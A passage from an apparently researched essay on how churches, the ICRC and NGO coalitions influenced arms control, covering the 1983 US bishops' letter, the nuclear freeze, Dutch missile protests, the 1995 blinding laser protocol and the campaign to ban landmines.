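Love (2026), a consultant to the Holy See's mission at the UN, ranks these kinds of documents by authority in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*. Constitutions, such as those of the Second Vatican Council, come first, followed by encyclicals such as *Pacem in Terris*, which are formal teaching letters from a pope. Papal remarks and pastoral letters from a single country's bishops come last, so Francis's address and the 1983 letter both rank low. Love calls the 1983 letter outdated, but says Francis later repeated his own judgment in an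 encyclical, *Fratelli Tutti*. Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical on AI also criticises deterrence.

The American bishops also gave the statements in their letter different levels of authority. They considered the ban on killing civilians binding on everyone, but described their opposition to the first use of nuclear weapons as a practical judgment that Catholics had to consider seriously but could reject. A Catholic official at the Pentagon could therefore disagree with them about NATO strategy without defying the Church.

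### What the Reagan administration wanted changed

The five members of Bernardin's committee ranged from Thomas Gumbleton, who headed the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi in the United States, to John O'Connor, who ran the Church's ministry to the armed forces. From July 1981 they held 14 hearings with 36 witnesses, including Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, theologians, physicians and peace protesters. They then circulated drafts and invited criticism, which gave the administration several chances to intervene.

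When news of the first draft leaked in June 1982, Reagan's national security adviser, William Clark, asked fellow Catholics to press the government's views on the bishops. The National Security Council's *Letter to Clare Boothe Luce Commenting on Draft Pastoral Letter* (1982) is a reply that his staff drafted in July for him to send to Luce, a prominent Catholic and former ambassador who had asked for comments on the draft. Weinberger wrote to Bernardin in September. In October Vernon Walters, a retired general working for the State Department, briefed the pope in Rome. In November, while 276 bishops debated the second draft in front of television cameras, Clark sent them an open letter complaining that they had ignored American proposals for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. The administration feared that the bishops would strengthen the peace movement and increase pressure for the West to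 disarm alone.

For a time this lobbying seemed to work. The third draft, released in April 1983, called for a "curb" on new nuclear weapons, where earlier drafts had demanded a "halt". Bernardin said the committee had made the text more "flexible" in line with the views of some conservative clergy and the administration, as Education Week (1983) reported. But the full conference restored "halt" in May and adopted the letter by 238 votes to 9. Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say "No" to Nuclear Arms* credits Reagan's officials with only two revisions, which acknowledged their interest in arms control and their opposition to targeting civilians.

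The bishops kept their rejection of the first use of nuclear weapons and their support for a complete test ban. They also opposed missiles that could destroy the other side's missiles but were themselves easy to hit, a description that fitted the MX missile Reagan wanted to build. White House officials then maintained that they disagreed with nothing the bishops had written.

### Churches in the freeze campaign

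The bishops' demand for a halt closely resembled that of the nuclear freeze campaign. In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, had proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* describes how religious activists helped turn her proposal into a mass movement. Randall Kehler, a Quaker, organised the first local votes in Massachusetts, and Jo and Nick Seidita started the Californian campaign within the Unitarian Universalist Society.

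On 12 June 1982, nearly a million people rallied for a nuclear freeze in New York's Central Park. That November, voters approved the freeze in eight of the nine states that held referendums, though only by 52 to 48 percent in California, Reagan's home state. A Newsweek poll in March had found 60 percent in favour, though 43 percent of respondents had not heard of the campaign.

White House aides thought the churches made the movement harder to dismiss. One of them, Red Cavaney, warned in April 1982 that activist clergy and churchgoers would lend it "thoughtful moral weight". The aides were also concerned about Catholic votes. Reagan had won Catholics by only 47 to 46 percent in 1980, and Republicans lost ground among them in the 1982 elections. That December, an unsigned letter circulating in the administration proposed using Reagan's opposition to abortion to counter the bishops.

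Protestants were divided. The evangelist Billy Graham supported a freeze, while Jerry Falwell, the founder of the conservative Moral Majority, bought newspaper advertisements against it. A Gallup poll found that evangelicals favoured a freeze by more than three to one. In March 1983 Reagan argued against the freeze in a speech to the National Association of Evangelicals, in which he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire".

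The campaign won little in Congress. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution that left the timing to the American and Soviet governments. A week later Congress funded the MX missile. The Senate rejected the freeze that autumn, and Reagan easily won re-election in 1984.

### The Dutch Interchurch Peace Council

Churches had more effect on policy in the Netherlands. In December 1979 NATO responded to a new Soviet missile, the SS-20, by deciding to place 572 American medium-range missiles in Western Europe and offering the Soviet Union negotiations over such weapons. NATO allotted 48 of the American missiles to the Netherlands, where an organised church campaign against nuclear weapons had begun two years earlier.

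Nine Dutch churches founded the Interchurch Peace Council (IKV) in the mid-1960s to encourage discussion of peace, mainly through an annual Peace Week. In March 1977 its chairman, Ben ter Veer, proposed a longer campaign to remove all nuclear weapons from Dutch soil. The Wilson Center's *The Inter-Church Peace Council and the Nuclear Arms Race*, which draws on the council's archive, shows that he wanted to address the population rather than foreign policy officials. About 400 local groups took the campaign door to door. *Hollanditis* (Forest and Herby, 1982), a sympathetic account, also describes thousands of parish evenings in the Netherlands Reformed Church, the country's largest Protestant denomination. These evenings led to a pastoral letter in November 1980 in which the church's synod condemned the possession of nuclear weapons, 37 years before Pope Francis did.

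The parishes mattered because many of their members voted for the Christian Democrats, who led the government. According to the Wilson Center's *Explaining Dutch Reservations About NATO's 1979 Dual-Track Decision*, Prime Minister Dries van Agt would have lost the support of many of his own party's members of parliament, and with it his coalition, if he had accepted the missiles unconditionally in 1979. He therefore endorsed NATO's plan but postponed the Dutch part for two years. In November 1981 some 400,000 people marched in Amsterdam, and the government postponed again. In October 1983, 550,000 people gathered in The Hague, in a country of 14 million.

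By June 1984 Van Agt's successor, Ruud Lubbers, had a coalition with 79 of the 150 seats, and at least nine Christian Democrats had doubts about his missile policy. Janssen (1984), writing from inside the council in *Le mouvement pour la paix dans les Pays-Bas*, describes Lubbers's compromise. The cabinet would decide in November 1985 and would accept the missiles if, by then, the Soviet Union had deployed more SS-20s and there was no arms agreement. NATO counted 441 SS-20s that autumn, up from 378, and Lubbers accepted the missiles. Opponents had collected almost 4 million signatures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Approve Missile Deployment Plan*, though Peer (2022), in *'Voordat de bom valt'*, gives nearly 3 million.

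Marches alone do not explain the six-year delay. More than a million West Germans protested in the autumn of 1983, as Becker-Schaum, Gassert and colleagues note in *The Nuclear Crisis, NATO's Double-Track Decision, and the Peace Movement*, but their government began deploying the missiles that year. The Dutch council could also reach wavering members of a governing party through their own voters, though it won only a delay. *Cruise Missiles and the Western Party System* (1986) interprets the 1984 compromise as an attempt to secure eventual deployment while weakening the peace movement. The missiles were due in 1988 but never arrived because the superpowers had by then agreed to abolish them.

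### Who brought about the INF Treaty?

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the SS-20s and the missiles NATO had deployed in response.

The peace movements' best claim to influence is over the "zero option", which Reagan proposed in November 1981, a month after about 300,000 people marched in Bonn. Under it, NATO would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped the SS-20s. Most observers thought Reagan had chosen terms Moscow was bound to refuse. If so, public pressure helped to put on record an offer that Washington could not easily withdraw once Moscow accepted it.

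Reagan's admirers think he had always wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. A column in Catholic Exchange argues that this made him more radical than his critics, who wanted to manage an arms race. Maar, however, argues that Reagan left nuclear policy largely to advisers who detested arms control, and that the freeze movement forced them to reconsider. Maar acknowledges that other historians doubt the movement had much influence.

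Gorbachev's arrival best explains the timing of the treaty. Soviet leaders had rejected the zero option, and they walked out of the talks in November 1983, when the first NATO missiles arrived. Gorbachev took office in 1985, and in 1987 he stopped insisting that a deal on these missiles wait for limits on Reagan's missile defence programme. He also agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States did. Reagan was president both when the talks failed and when they succeeded, and the marches had peaked years before the treaty.

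Gorbachev gave up Soviet missiles in return for the removal of American ones, which were in Europe because governments had overruled the protesters. This is awkward for the churches, because NATO would have had less to trade if the movements had stopped the deployment.

### Churches that bless the bomb

Religious authority can also make nuclear weapons more respectable. Dmitry Adamsky's *Russian Nuclear Orthodoxy* (2019) traces how the Russian Orthodox Church and the country's nuclear forces grew close after the Soviet collapse. In the 1990s, when the weapons laboratories and missile units had lost much of their money and prestige, the Church gave them public support and a sense of mission. Priests now minister to nuclear units and bless their weapons, and the branches of the nuclear forces have patron saints. The weapons designers' patron is Saint Seraphim, whose monastery stood in Sarov,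 the closed town where Soviet scientists built their first bomb.

The Russian priests have the same kind of authority as the American bishops, but they tell officers that their work is a sacred duty. Their task is also easier because they bless what the state already wants to do.

### Did the churches change more than language?

Realists, who hold that states act mainly on power and security, can argue that the churches changed little beyond what leaders said. NZPA-Reuter's *N-arms should be abolished, says P.M* reported that after the Amsterdam march Van Agt told his party nuclear weapons should be abolished, but kept Dutch policy tied to NATO and to East-West talks. In Washington, White House aide James Cicconi recommended adopting the language of the freeze to "win the propaganda battle". By 1985 Reagan was publicly calling for the total elimination of nuclear weapons while his government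 kept building new ones.

One reply is that governments would not have worked so hard for religious approval if it were worthless. Clark lobbied the bishops, and Russian commanders made use of priests. The Dutch delay is better evidence, because the government changed what it did as well as what it said, and cabinet records link the delay to members of parliament whom the churches were trying to influence.

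But no nuclear-armed state has given up deterrence because a church condemned it. The Dutch had a smaller decision to make, whether to host 48 of an ally's missiles, and they could postpone it for six years while the ally continued to protect them.

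## How the Red Cross helped to ban blinding lasers before they were widely used

The churches asked governments to give up weapons that their defence plans already depended on. The ICRC asked for less when it took up the issue of blinding lasers, because armies in the 1980s were still developing them and had not decided how much they wanted them. Soldiers already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. The new devices would aim the beam at an enemy's sights, sensors or eyes.

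The eye focuses visible and near-infrared light onto a tiny spot on the retina, which makes a laser beam about 100,000 times more intense. A beam too weak to burn skin can therefore destroy the centre of the retina before the victim blinks. Binoculars make the injury worse by gathering more light. Goggles help little, according to the ICRC's *Blinding laser weapons*, because they block only known wavelengths and a weapon can fire at several.

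### Four meetings of experts

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973 (Arkin 1995, *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*). In 1986 it tried again with Switzerland at the International Conference of the Red Cross, where governments and Red Cross societies meet. Their draft resolution treated the use of lasers against people as illegal because it would cause unnecessary suffering. Louise Doswald-Beck, one of the ICRC lawyers who worked for the ban, recalls that a few interested states opposed the draft and that most others thought such weapons were science fiction (Doswald-Beck 1996, *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*). The conference only appealed to governments to take care when developing new weapons.

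ICRC staff then searched military journals, found evidence that the weapons were real, and called four meetings:

- In June 1989 laser specialists, military experts, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers discussed whether anyone would manufacture the weapons in quantity, whether they would usually blind, and whether the law already forbade them.
- In mid-1990 a smaller group studied what battlefield lasers do to the eye.
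- In November 1990 surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war injuries.
- In April 1991, 37 officials from 22 countries considered the law and the policy, together with some of the scientists.

The ICRC held the November meeting because opponents of a ban had said that blindness was no worse than other wounds. The meeting gave the ICRC an answer based on medical records before formal negotiations started. The officials at the April meeting attended in a personal capacity, much as Soviet and Western scientists did at Pugwash, so they could discuss a ban without committing their governments.

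The meetings produced evidence but not much political interest. The ICRC drafted a resolution for the next Red Cross conference, due in late 1991, but the conference did not meet as planned. Many officials accepted that the law should protect civilians but doubted that it limited what one could do to an enemy soldier in battle.

In 1993 the ICRC published the experts' findings as a book, *Blinding Weapons*, and sent it to every state. In September 1994 it published an eight-page brochure for people unlikely to read the book. Its cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The ICRC had rarely campaigned publicly against a particular weapon, and the closest precedent was its protest against poison gas in 1918. National Red Cross societies lobbied their governments, and the World Medical Association and organisations of blind people and veterans joined the appeal.

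### From a medical finding to a legal claim

The ICRC based its legal argument on the ban on unnecessary suffering, so it had to show that blindness was much worse than an ordinary wound and that the extra harm served no military purpose.

The ICRC's medical evidence mainly concerned how severe the injury is. The ICRC estimated that 60 percent of war casualties survive and recover fully, whereas a destroyed retina does not heal and no artificial eye restores sight. People get 80 to 90 percent of their sensory information through their eyes, so sudden blindness leaves many victims dependent on others and severely depressed. A broken leg also takes a soldier out of the battle, but the soldier can usually expect to walk again. Blinding a soldier permanently therefore causes much more suffering while giving the attacker almost no extra advantage in that battle.

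The US Army's lawyers had rejected this reasoning in September 1988. In a memorandum reproduced in the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law*, they argued that the law could not sensibly allow armies to kill soldiers while requiring that wounds heal when the war ends. They considered lasers more humane than bullets, mines and shell fragments, which also blind people and often kill them. They added that American disability tables treated blindness as equal to other permanent disabilities. Under a ban, they argued, a laser used to measure the distance to a tank could still lawfully blind soldiers riding on it, but the same army could not aim a laser at a soldier walking ten metres away.

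In reply to the claim that blinding lasers were humane, the ICRC pointed out that armies meant to use them alongside guns, and a blinded soldier is easier to shoot. An attacker who cannot see whether the beam has worked will probably fire anyway. Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) cites a legal review in which the Army conceded part of this, saying that soldiers would use the lasers only at ranges where the enemy was also exposed to other lawful weapons that could blind, maim or kill.

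The tank example is harder to answer. The ICRC pointed out that the law also forbids attacks on civilians while accepting that some die when an army bombs a military target. But unlike a civilian, the soldier beside the tank is a lawful target. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* describes a similar anomaly, that an army may burn a soldier to death with a laser but may not use one designed to blind him. It also doubts that the law should depend on blindness remaining incurable. Still, the 1988 memorandum accepted that armies may not alter a weapon solely to make wounds worse, so even it did not treat a right to kill as a right to inflict any injury.

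The experts who met in April 1991 never agreed on whether blinding by laser was already illegal, but nearly all of them wanted a treaty, which did not require them to settle the question. Christopher Greenwood, one of the lawyers at the 1989 meeting, had said that the social consequences of an injury probably fell outside the existing legal test, but that states could properly consider them when deciding whether to make a new rule. The medical evidence was more persuasive as a reason to change the law than as proof that blinding by laser was already illegal.

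### How the Pentagon changed its position

In 1993 France asked for a conference to review the CCW, mainly because of landmines. The agenda had room for a new protocol only because Sweden kept pressing for one. By January 1995, 25 states supported a ban on blinding lasers, and the United States was the only country at the preparatory talks to oppose any protocol at all. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said that the trouble a ban would cause for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits". In February President Clinton told members of Congress that the subject would distract negotiators from landmines.

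That spring the Chinese company Norinco offered a tripod-mounted laser, the ZM-87, at an arms fair in South-East Asia. In its sales leaflet, the company promised that the laser would "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. Governments that had thought the danger remote could now read in the specifications that the laser was able to injure eyes at two to three kilometres.

In May Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes, most of them unknown to the public and to most of Congress. The most advanced was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which fitted on an M-16 rifle and could burn a retina from 3,000 feet away. Its official purpose was to attack optical equipment, but Human Rights Watch explained that a beam aimed at a simple gunsight passes through the glass and injures the person behind it.

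Doswald-Beck credits this report, the press coverage and further ICRC contacts with prompting a high-level Pentagon review. Some in the armed forces also had doubts. Anthony Zinni, the American commander in Somalia, had refused to let his troops use experimental lasers to dazzle people. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress urged Defense Secretary William Perry to prohibit deliberate blinding.

The Pentagon was still undecided late that summer. On 31 August the Army awarded a $16.8 million contract for 50 LCMS weapons and 25 training units. The next day Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations to ban them.

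Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) welcomed the change but warned that the wording seemed designed to let every existing American programme continue. This proved too pessimistic, as the Pentagon cancelled the LCMS on 5 October, when the negotiations in Vienna were almost finished. The cancellation is the best evidence that the pressure changed the Pentagon's conduct as well as its language, because the Army could have defended the weapon under Perry's wording as a device against optical equipment.

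### What the protocol prohibits

The conference adopted Protocol IV on 13 October 1995. Its four short articles follow the ICRC's position on some points and the military powers' position on others.

Article 1 prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind permanently, whether that is their only purpose in combat or one of several. The Americans proposed the words "specifically designed", which France understood to mean "exclusively". Under that reading, a manufacturer could have escaped the ban by giving a weapon a second purpose. The American delegation said it meant the words to cover weapons with several functions too, and the ICRC insisted on writing that meaning into the text. This was probably the ICRC's most useful contribution in Vienna, because it closed a large loophole.

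The article protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. It leaves out people looking through binoculars or a gunsight, who are the most vulnerable to lasers and often the most attractive targets. The phrase "unenhanced vision" also came from the Pentagon.

Article 1 also forbids parties to transfer blinding lasers to any state or other group. Austria pressed for this rule because a party might otherwise supply a country outside the treaty. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but four states objected that inspectors would then have to check factories, and the conference dropped the idea. Parties may therefore still develop, build and store the weapons.

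Article 2 requires parties to take "all feasible precautions", including training, to avoid permanently blinding people with any laser system. Sweden and the ICRC had wanted a plain ban on blinding as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States feared that their soldiers might be charged with war crimes after accidents with laser rangefinders. Germany replied that delegates should worry more about the victims, and proposed a ban on ordering soldiers to blind. China thought this was too weak, because it would not cover a soldier who acted without orders. The final wording places the duty on states rather than individual soldiers.

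Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate laser use, "including laser systems used against optical equipment". Arkin concludes that the protocol, read literally, prohibits only lasers used against the naked eye. Doswald-Beck's reading is stricter. She argues that a laser does nothing to a pair of binoculars, so blinding the person who holds them is the direct effect of the attack and cannot be incidental. Her reading fits the word "incidental" better, but the drafters added the clause about optical equipment at the last minute, apparently to win over states that wanted such lasers.

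Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible, seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to vision worse than 20/200 in both eyes. A person with 20/200 vision sees at 20 feet only what someone with normal vision can see at 200 feet. An eye specialist whom the ICRC brought to Vienna explained that this scale measures blur, but a laser destroys part of the retina. Delegates kept the number anyway, because some wanted a fixed standard for judging violations.

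### A blinder, a rangefinder and a dazzler

A party may not use or transfer a rifle-mounted laser designed to burn the retinas of infantry, even if the laser also disables night-vision equipment. The case is harder if the makers say they designed it only to attack gunsights. It may then fall outside Article 1, though by Doswald-Beck's reasoning the army could not excuse the resulting blindness as incidental.

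A rangefinder measures distance by timing the reflection of a laser pulse. Peters (1996) notes in *Blinding Laser Weapons* that the one on the American M1 tank works at a wavelength that reaches the retina, so it can blind someone looking towards it. The rangefinder is legal because it was not designed to blind people, but its owner must train crews and take other feasible precautions, such as buying eye-safe models. The protocol does not plainly forbid a soldier to blind someone on purpose with a rangefinder. Doswald-Beck thinks that Article 2 rules out any order to do so. Mexico, Ecuador and Iran said in Vienna that the protocol prohibited deliberate blinding, but the United States objected to such statements.

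A dazzler floods the eyes with light to briefly stop a driver or spoil a gunman's aim. Article 1 does not cover dazzlers designed only for a temporary effect. However, a beam that dazzles at long range can injure someone much closer. The ICRC argued before the negotiations that intentional flash-blinding was "virtually impossible" in war because the safe and harmful energy levels were so close together. That was too categorical, as American forces later used dazzlers in Iraq. Still, a state that deploys dazzlers must take precautions against permanent injury, and a dazzler also designed to blind at short range would be illegal.

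The protocol was ambiguous, and people in Washington soon disagreed about what it banned. In November 1995 an Army lawyer wrote that the negotiators had outlawed only mass blinding, not the blinding of an individual soldier. Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Lane Evans complained to Perry that this interpretation would make the protocol meaningless. Perry rejected the lawyer's reading in May 1996 and said that the Pentagon did not intend to pay for weapons it could not use. The protocol has no inspectors, so in this case two legislators monitored how the Pentagon read it.

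### Did governments give up anything valuable?

The obvious realist explanation for the protocol is that governments banned a poor weapon. Crootof (2015) makes a careful version of this argument in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*. States knew exactly what they were giving up, had not yet built the weapon into their forces, and could often get the same result from dazzlers. They also kept every other military laser.

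Human Rights Watch supplied much of the evidence for this view. Its interviews with people in the American programmes suggested that the weapons had "very limited" military utility. The weapons needed a clear line of sight, and their operators could not easily tell whether they had hit anything. By one estimate, the United States had spent more than $400 million without fully fielding a system. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official who had less reason than campaigners to play down the weapons' value, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

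Yet parts of the armed forces wanted these lasers. Army studies in the early 1980s had called them highly effective. The Army planned to buy about 2,500 LCMS units in a $275 million programme. It had also sent prototypes of two other lasers to the Gulf War, though troops did not use them. The Marine Corps ranked a laser weapon fourteenth among the 29 items it most needed for close combat. China had a model ready to sell.

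The LCMS is stronger evidence than American opposition to the ban, because Washington may have been protecting its rangefinders rather than its blinding lasers. The Army ordered the LCMS on 31 August and the Pentagon cancelled it on 5 October. It had not become less useful in that time, but it had become politically harder to keep. Its low military value made it easy to give up, but had not stopped the programme in the previous two decades. Senior officials seem to have examined that value closely only after Congress, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch made them defend the weapon.

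The ICRC's experts also gave advanced armies a selfish reason to accept a ban. Portable lasers would be easy to copy, so any lead would last 20 or 30 years at most. The Marine Corps already feared that enemy lasers would stop its troops from using binoculars or even looking towards the enemy. A country whose soldiers relied on expensive optics had a lot to lose if everyone could buy a cheap blinding weapon. Without the ICRC's technical work, this argument would not have been credible.

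### Compliance and the argument over precedent

Protocol IV took effect on 30 July 1998. More than 100 states have joined, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, although the United States joined only in 2009. Iran and North Korea have not joined. The original text covered only wars between states, but in 2001 the parties amended the CCW to extend its existing protocols to civil wars for states that accept the change.

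Crootof found that no party had violated the ban and no state had used a permanently blinding laser in armed conflict. Most weapons treaties have a worse record, though nobody inspects laser factories, and an investigator might struggle to tell a deliberate attack from an accident with a laser rangefinder. The weapon also had more of a history than the phrase "banned before use" suggests. British warships carried a laser dazzle sight in the early 1980s, and American military intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran-Iraq war.

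Lasers have become far more common. Armies still rely on rangefinders and target designators, and Vice's *How the US Quietly Field Tests Blinding Laser Weapons* mentions laser weapons on American ships and trucks. In February 2023 the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding some of its crew with a laser, which China denied. Even if the accusation was true, the protocol would not have prohibited a device designed only to dazzle. At a 2022 webinar held by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the consultant Peter Herby suggested states could discuss dazzling without renegotiating the protocol. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch said fear of reopening the protocol had kept states from discussing in depth how it was working.

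Campaigners often cite the protocol as proof that states can ban a weapon before armies depend on it. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* offers it as a model for banning autonomous weapons, and argues that negotiators can act on foreseeable suffering and the risk of proliferation, and can ban one use of a technology without stopping its other uses. Crootof replies that early bans tend to succeed when the weapon is easy to define and armies have a substitute, but have failed against more useful weapons, such as submarines.

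The protocol shows that a state can change its mind after spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a weapon, but its negotiators had unusual advantages. They could describe the injury precisely, and they could ban the weapon without restricting the rangefinders that armies valued most. Matheson said at the same webinar that the narrow scope had helped to win over reluctant states. An earlier attempt to ban a weapon in advance went much worse. In 1899 governments at The Hague renounced projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas, and within two decades their armies had fired millions of gas shells at one another.

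## How a coalition and willing governments banned landmines

The conference that banned blinding lasers in October 1995 had met mainly to deal with landmines, but its delegates could not agree on them. Almost every army had mines and most officers thought them useful, whereas few armies had blinding lasers. Yet in September 1997 about 90 governments met in Oslo under different rules and negotiated a treaty that banned anti-personnel mines outright.

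### Why mines go on killing after a war

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive charge that its victim sets off. The ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996) describes two main types. A blast mine lies on or just under the ground and explodes under a pressure of about 5 to 50 kilograms, so a child can trigger it. A fragmentation mine usually has a tripwire and throws pieces of metal over a wide area. In one version, a small charge first lifts the mine to about stomach height. Anti-tank mines need 100 to 300 kilograms of pressure, and the 1997 treaty does not cover them.

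Unlike a rifle, a landmine remains dangerous after the army that laid it goes home, and a farmer or returning refugee may step on it decades later. Mines from the Second World War were still injuring people in Libya 50 years later. The United Nations estimated that a mine was at least ten times as likely to kill or injure a civilian after the fighting as a soldier during it. Clearance is slow, partly because many modern mines are plastic and contain too little metal for a detector to find. Removing a $3 mine cost between $200 and $1,000.

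### What surgeons and deminers knew

Until about 1990 doctors regarded mine wounds as much like other war wounds. Coupland (1997), an ICRC surgeon, wrote in *Antipersonnel mines* that surgeons understood the difference only when they had to treat large numbers of mine injuries. Coupland and Korver (1991), in *Injuries from antipersonnel mines*, analysed 757 patients from two ICRC hospitals. Those who had stepped on a buried mine needed the most blood and operating time, and surgeons almost always had to amputate a leg. The blast drives soil deep into the wound. A child who survives needs further treatment for years because the bone of the amputated limb keeps growing.

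In 1994 UN teams removed some 85,000 mines, while armies and guerrillas laid between 2 and 5 million new ones. At that rate nobody could clear the world's minefields, and deminers with years of experience began to argue that the supply of new mines had to stop.

Some of the campaign's best-known numbers were much weaker. In *Antipersonnel landmines*, Giannou (1997) called the claim that over 100 million mines lay buried around the world a fiction, because no one knew how many there were. Giannou was the medical coordinator of the ICRC's own campaign for a ban. The global totals helped to attract attention, but the case for a ban did not depend on them, because hospital records documented the amputees.

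### The coalition and the first moratoria

Two organisations, the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and the German medical charity Medico International, started the campaign in November 1991, according to RFE/RL's *Nobel Peace Prize Awarded To Landmine Group* (1997). In October 1992 they formally established the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) with Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Physicians for Human Rights and the Mines Advisory Group, a British charity that clears mines. Between them, the six groups fitted artificial limbs, dug up mines and investigated the companies that made them, so they could answer most questions an official might ask. They wanted a ban on the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of mines, and more money for clearance and for victims. Jody Williams, the campaign's coordinator, recalled in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*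 (1999) that most governments called the idea utopian.

The ICBL was a loose network, and national campaigns did much of its work. By 1997 more than 1,000 organisations in some 60 countries had joined. A Belgian or Cambodian group could lobby its own government in its own language, and officials could not easily dismiss it as foreign interference. Survivors were often the campaign's most effective speakers. Tun Channareth, a former Cambodian soldier who had lost both legs to a mine, travelled in his wheelchair to negotiations where diplomats discussed fuses and self-destruct timers in front of him. He later accepted the Nobel Peace Prize on the campaign's behalf.

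Governments began to act separately well before a treaty existed. In October 1992 the United States suspended exports of anti-personnel mines for a year under a law promoted by Patrick Leahy and Lane Evans, the two legislators who later fought over the laser protocol. Belgium passed the first national ban in 1995. Campaigners elsewhere could now cite these measures, and Belgium's ban in particular, when a defence ministry called a ban unthinkable. A country that sold few mines lost little by suspending exports, so the early moratoria are better evidence of a change in declared positions than of military sacrifice.

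The ICRC decided to support a total ban in February 1994, and in 1995 it began a media campaign with a potential audience of over 700 million people, according to *The Banning of Anti-personnel Landmines*. The ICRC and the ICBL divided the work in a way that suited both. Maslen and Herby, who had represented the ICRC in the treaty negotiations, explain in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998) that the ICBL could attack a particular government by name, whereas the ICRC had access to military circles that campaigners often lacked.

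### An attack on the claim of military value

That access had not helped much at first. In January 1994 the ICRC invited military experts from several governments to a meeting in Geneva, and they unanimously told it that mines were legitimate and had no workable substitute. They blamed civilian casualties on irregular forces in civil wars and said that disciplined armies used mines responsibly.

The ICRC then commissioned a study of whether this was true. Its main author was Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had worked in combat engineering and weapons research and had then advised the UN on mine clearance. He later described his move from teaching the use of mines to advising against them as "quite a conversion" (Blagden 2004, *Anti-personnel Landmines*). He examined 26 conflicts since 1940, from the North African desert campaign to the 1995 border war between Ecuador and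 Peru. For each, he asked whether the armies had marked, mapped and guarded their minefields as their own manuals required, and whether the mines had made a difference to the fighting.

His answer to the first question was that they seldom had. In Korea, shellfire and heavy rain ruined the markings, and Australian troops walked into an unrecorded Canadian minefield. Rhodesia built a 359-kilometre minefield against guerrillas but stopped watching it properly after a few months, and the guerrillas dug through it with shovels. The main exception was India and Pakistan, whose disciplined armies fought short wars, mapped their minefields and cleared them soon afterwards, largely because they wanted the farmland back.

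Blagden found no war in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. Iraq laid an estimated 9 million mines of all types in Kuwait. American planners expected one division to need 18 hours to get through the Iraqi defences, but it took two hours. Mines also hurt the side that laid them. Chinese troops in Korea regularly dug up UN mines for their own use, and the Viet Cong did the same with American ones.

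Eight military experts from eight countries met in February 1996 and endorsed the conclusion that the human cost of landmines far outweighed their limited usefulness. By August 1997, 55 serving and retired officers from 19 countries supported that conclusion, including Peter de la Billière, who had commanded British forces in the Gulf War.

The study has weaknesses. The ICRC commissioned it after deciding to seek a ban, and Blagden was one of the eight experts who approved his own conclusions. None of the 55 officers came from the United States, Russia or China. Blagden used only public sources, which contained very little about anti-personnel mines. That lack of records is poor evidence that the mines had no effect. Mines can also save a platoon without changing the outcome of a war. Australia's defence minister, Ian McLachlan, disputed the passage on Vietnam in a letter that the ICRC printed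 in the study. He insisted that Australian engineers had scrupulously fenced and recorded their minefields.

Still, the generals found the study hard to rebut. Defence ministries had long treated the value of these mines as too obvious to need proof, and they had no published research of their own to answer Blagden's. Foreign ministers who wanted a ban could now quote soldiers in support of it. In April 1996 fifteen retired American commanders, among them Norman Schwarzkopf, made the same case to President Clinton in an open letter.

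### Why the CCW produced only restrictions

The CCW review conference held its final session that month. More than 40 states already favoured a total ban, but the consensus rule meant they needed the agreement of Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which did not support one. Many delegations defended the mines that their countries' armies held or factories made. According to the ICRC's study, they wanted the protocol either interpreted or rewritten to allow these weapons.

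The protocol governments adopted on 3 May 1996 extended the existing rules on mines to civil wars and outlawed anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find. But states could delay complying with the ban on undetectable mines, and Goldblat, in *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons*, calculated that the grace period might last more than a decade. The protocol also encouraged armies to switch to mines that destroy or disable themselves. Campaigners disliked this because rich countries could replace their old mines with new ones, and because some of the new mines would fail to deactivate. The protocol's definition of anti-personnel mines covered only those "primarily designed" to be set off by a person, so a manufacturer could try to avoid the rules by claiming that a mine had another main purpose.

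### Canada's deadline and a forum without a veto

As the conference closed, Canada announced a meeting for states that wanted a complete ban. Fifty governments took part in Ottawa that October, and 24 more sent observers. The participants expected to leave with a declaration and a plan of work. But in his closing speech, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty that did not yet exist. Most of the governments had no warning of the invitation. The ICRC's president, the UN Secretary-General and the ICBL supported him at once.

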